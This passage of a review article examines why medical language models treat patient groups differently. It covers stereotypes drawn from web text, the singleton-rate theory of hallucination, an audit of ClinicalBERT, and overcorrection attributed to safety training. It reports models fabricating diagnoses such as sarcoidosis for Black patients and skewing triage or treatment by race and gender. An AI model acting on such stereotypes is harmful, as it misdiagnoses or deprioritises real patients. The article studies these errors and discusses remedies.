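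Web text may supply part of the stereotype. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a 1.2-trillion-token collection of the kind that developers use for training. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, but 46% of those terms referred to Black people. That figure is probably too high, because "black" is also a colour and writers often leave white patients' race unstated. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients even more than the text did. Relative to real cases, the text contained too few mentions of Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, while GPT-4 produced too many such patients. Word counts therefore can't fully explain the stereotype.

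A model that writes about stereotyped patients also won't necessarily misdiagnose real ones. According to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups, but Ito and colleagues found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Horiuchi and colleagues found no such difference for GPT-5 when it worked from written descriptions.

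### Do models weigh group information correctly?

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested this with simulated patients, so they knew exactly how much weight each piece of information deserved. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose which of two patients should have priority. Some of the numbers describing each patient differed between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how well those numbers predicted risk. They then replaced one patient's numbers with the values the patient would have had in the other group.

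For comparison, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the same 80 examples that the language models saw. When the group-linked numbers were useless, the swap did not change the statistical model's choices on average. When the numbers were most useful, it changed the chance of choosing the patient by 23 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the change was 24 points when the numbers were useless and 21 when they were most useful. It gave the numbers about the right weight when they mattered only because it gave them about the same weight whether or not they were useful.

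The other models also adjusted far too little, which is strong evidence that language models don't simply apply correct statistics about groups. The task was artificial, however. In a version based on real hospital records, swapping the type of insurance and the source of admission changed Claude's average choice by only 0.2 points. But in a version where the data justified a shift of 10 points, changing the insurance from private to Medicaid moved it by 40 points.

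A model's explanations can also contradict each other about prevalence. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes prompts that contained only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. Some of one model's explanations stated that diabetes is more common in white Americans, and others that it is more common in Black and Hispanic Americans. Accurate knowledge of prevalence can't explain an error from such a model.

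### Facts that appear only once in training

A model can also do worse for a group because its training data contains too little about that group, even if no stereotype is involved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents the relevant theory, which concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

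The key quantity is the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, because it estimates how many facts the model has never seen. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample of text, the sample must have missed many others. A model that gives dates for those missing birthdays as readily as the training text gives dates will have to invent them.

For a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

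error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. With a singleton rate of 20% and ten billion examples, the error rate is at least 19.3% minus δ. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to 7.7% minus δ.

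*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of this relationship, likewise treats the singleton rate and miscalibration as the two quantities that matter in practice. The guarantee does not cover models that have been trained further, and a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for this kind of training to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data.

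None of these three papers tests whether this applies to patient groups, so what follows is an inference. If a larger share of the facts about one group's health appear only once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate more when asked about that group. Such facts probably include how a rare rash looks on dark skin, or the brand name of a drug sold only in a patient's home country. But many medical facts are the same for everyone, so a model trained on little text about Hispanic patients can still state the right dose of penicillin for them.

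Thin data is a poor explanation for the fabricated sarcoidosis. GPT-5.4 named that disease in 77 of 100 replies about young Black patients, whereas a model that lacks the facts should give varied answers. Black people also don't seem to be missing from medical text, since they appeared often in the web collection. The explanation is more plausible for Hispanic people, who make up 19% of the US population but accounted for only 8% of the racial terms near diseases.

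Changing a model's training data can change how its errors differ between patient groups. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a large healthcare collection with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models tended to overprescribe opioids for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribe them for elderly patients, while the web-trained models showed different patterns. Because the differences vary this much with the training text, they seem more likely to come from peculiarities of each dataset than from one shared prejudice, though too few examples is only one possible cause.

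### Do clinical models copy their training notes?

If models imitate the records they learn from, their associations should match those in the records. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, checked this for ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model that fills in missing words and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and sex, and recorded how the probability of words such as "agitated" or "refused" changed. Soetan compared these changes with how often each word appeared in the notes of patients of that race.

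Soetan reports 32 significant associations, 21 of which went in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model was less likely to fill in "refused" for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias and rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

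The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The paper's detailed results list only 17 significant associations. One concerns white women, for whom there is no separate word count, and 13 of the other 16 do contradict the notes. The main problem is that the word counts seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 words, and every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, as one would expect if each step were a single occurrence in samples of only about 2,400 and 2,100 words. If so, "agitated" appeared once in the Hispanic patients' notes, and one more occurrence would have turned a contradiction into a match.

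ClinicalBERT started as BERT, a general language model, so the associations may also have come from BERT's earlier training. The audit is therefore weak evidence about where the bias came from. It is also weak evidence about today's models, which write whole notes and receive much more training after their initial training.

### Flattened and reversed differences

If models imitated unequal care, they would undertreat Black patients' pain, as American doctors have done. But in the pain audit, the few differences that remained after statistical correction favoured Black patients. Lee and colleagues also found that several models gave white men the lowest priority in triage. Overcorrection during safety training is a reasonable guess in both cases, but confirming it would require testing the same models before and after that training.

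In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in mental health questionnaires as people of different races, gender identities, incomes and relationship statuses, producing 28,800 sets of answers. Keough then compared the depression scores with those from a US national survey. The models largely erased two of the three racial differences measured in the survey, kept the third, between Asian and white people, and exaggerated the difference between low and high incomes. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, were also too high for every group with survey data, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on average.

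| Difference in average depression score | US population | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus white | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus white | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

A model with accurate knowledge of prevalence would have reproduced the population column. The income gap looks like a stereotype, although the comparison overstates how far it exceeds the true gap. The prompts described low-income patients as being on Medicaid, and poor Americans on Medicaid have higher depression scores than other poor Americans. Using poor Americans on Medicaid for the comparison raises the true gap to about 3.3 points.

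The missing Black-white gap could come from safety training that discourages racial differences, but the results varied by model. Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed the gap, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 reproduced about two thirds of it. The true gap is only a third of a point, so the models may not have learned it. Keough proposes that the models have learned a few pictures of a depressed person and adjust them to fit the description, but a general tendency to avoid extreme answers on questionnaires could produce some of the same results.

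For some groups, nobody can check the prevalence explanation. The simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher than the simulated cisgender women, and no US survey has released the data needed to tell whether that difference is accurate.

Wu and Xiao found a possible sign of learned caution. When they gave the same numbers names related to neighbourhood and occupation instead of biomarker names, and showed the models no examples, the models relied on the numbers 7 to 21 points less. Some of the drop has a simpler cause, since a high "community health index" suggests a healthier patient.

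A model that is cautious about explicit labels may still have other biases. Soetan cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which language models made racist decisions based on people's dialect, even after training meant to reduce bias. An auditor who finds that a model favours patients labelled as Black should also test how it responds to dialect before concluding that the bias has reversed.

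### When a pattern counts as social bias

Researchers can reasonably say that a model's errors track social bias if they predicted the direction of the errors from known human disparities, the difference between patient groups persists across several cues and tasks, and neither disease prevalence nor case mix explains it.

Researchers have to state their prediction before the test because almost any result can be made to fit an explanation afterwards. If a model recommends more opioids for Black patients, one researcher could call it a correction of past undertreatment and another could call it careless prescribing. It also matters whether a difference persists across different names and wordings, because a single name or word can produce one.

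The kidney estimates from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closest to meeting this standard. Their direction matches a known fault in medical practice, the same fault appears in answers about lung capacity, and prevalence is irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to give women less urgent triage levels is a less certain case. The effect remained when only the word for gender changed, but it comes from a single task, and some emergencies are less common in women than in men with the same complaint.

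A model's written explanations can suggest where to look for social bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 3,128 automatic flags for explanations that used a group stereotype as evidence, 24 of which were classed as clinically dangerous. No clinician confirmed the flags, and more than half fell into a category called "Other". An automatic check may also flag explanations that use disease prevalence properly, as a doctor would.

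### Why the cause matters if patients are harmed anyway

One objection to separating these explanations is that a harmful disparity needs correcting whatever its cause. A woman who waits too long for treatment is no better off if the reason was thin data, and developers could use a demand for proof of bias as an excuse to delay. This is a good reason to act quickly, so a hospital that finds a harmful gap should restrict the tool or have clinicians check its output before anyone knows the cause.

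A lasting repair depends on the cause. Deleting race from the prompt is a popular remedy. In the tests by Omiye and colleagues, it would have worked for lung capacity, where the models gave race-based answers only if the question mentioned race, but not for kidney function, where they gave the old equation either way. Correcting that error requires the current equation, preferably in a calculator that the model has to use.

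If errors differ between groups because disease prevalence differs, removing the patient's group from the input can discard useful information. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* reports that language models predicted risk better overall when they had demographic details, though it warns that the gains may come from unreliable shortcuts. A safer rule is to let group membership affect which diseases the model considers but require clinical evidence before it names one.

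When a model imitates the tone of biased notes, the notes may need rewording. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested a method in which the model rewrites a stigmatising note in neutral language, keeping the clinical facts, before it makes a decision. Such rewriting could not supply facts that the model never learned, so thin data requires more examples or a reference source that the model can consult.

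Kalai and colleagues also propose that developers stop scoring models in a way that rewards guessing. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. This should reduce hallucinations, but patients from a group with thin data would get "I don't know" more often than other patients, which is safer than a false answer but still worse service.

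Overcorrection and stereotyping require nearly opposite fixes. If safety training is why some models give white men the lowest priority in triage, more of it could widen the gap.
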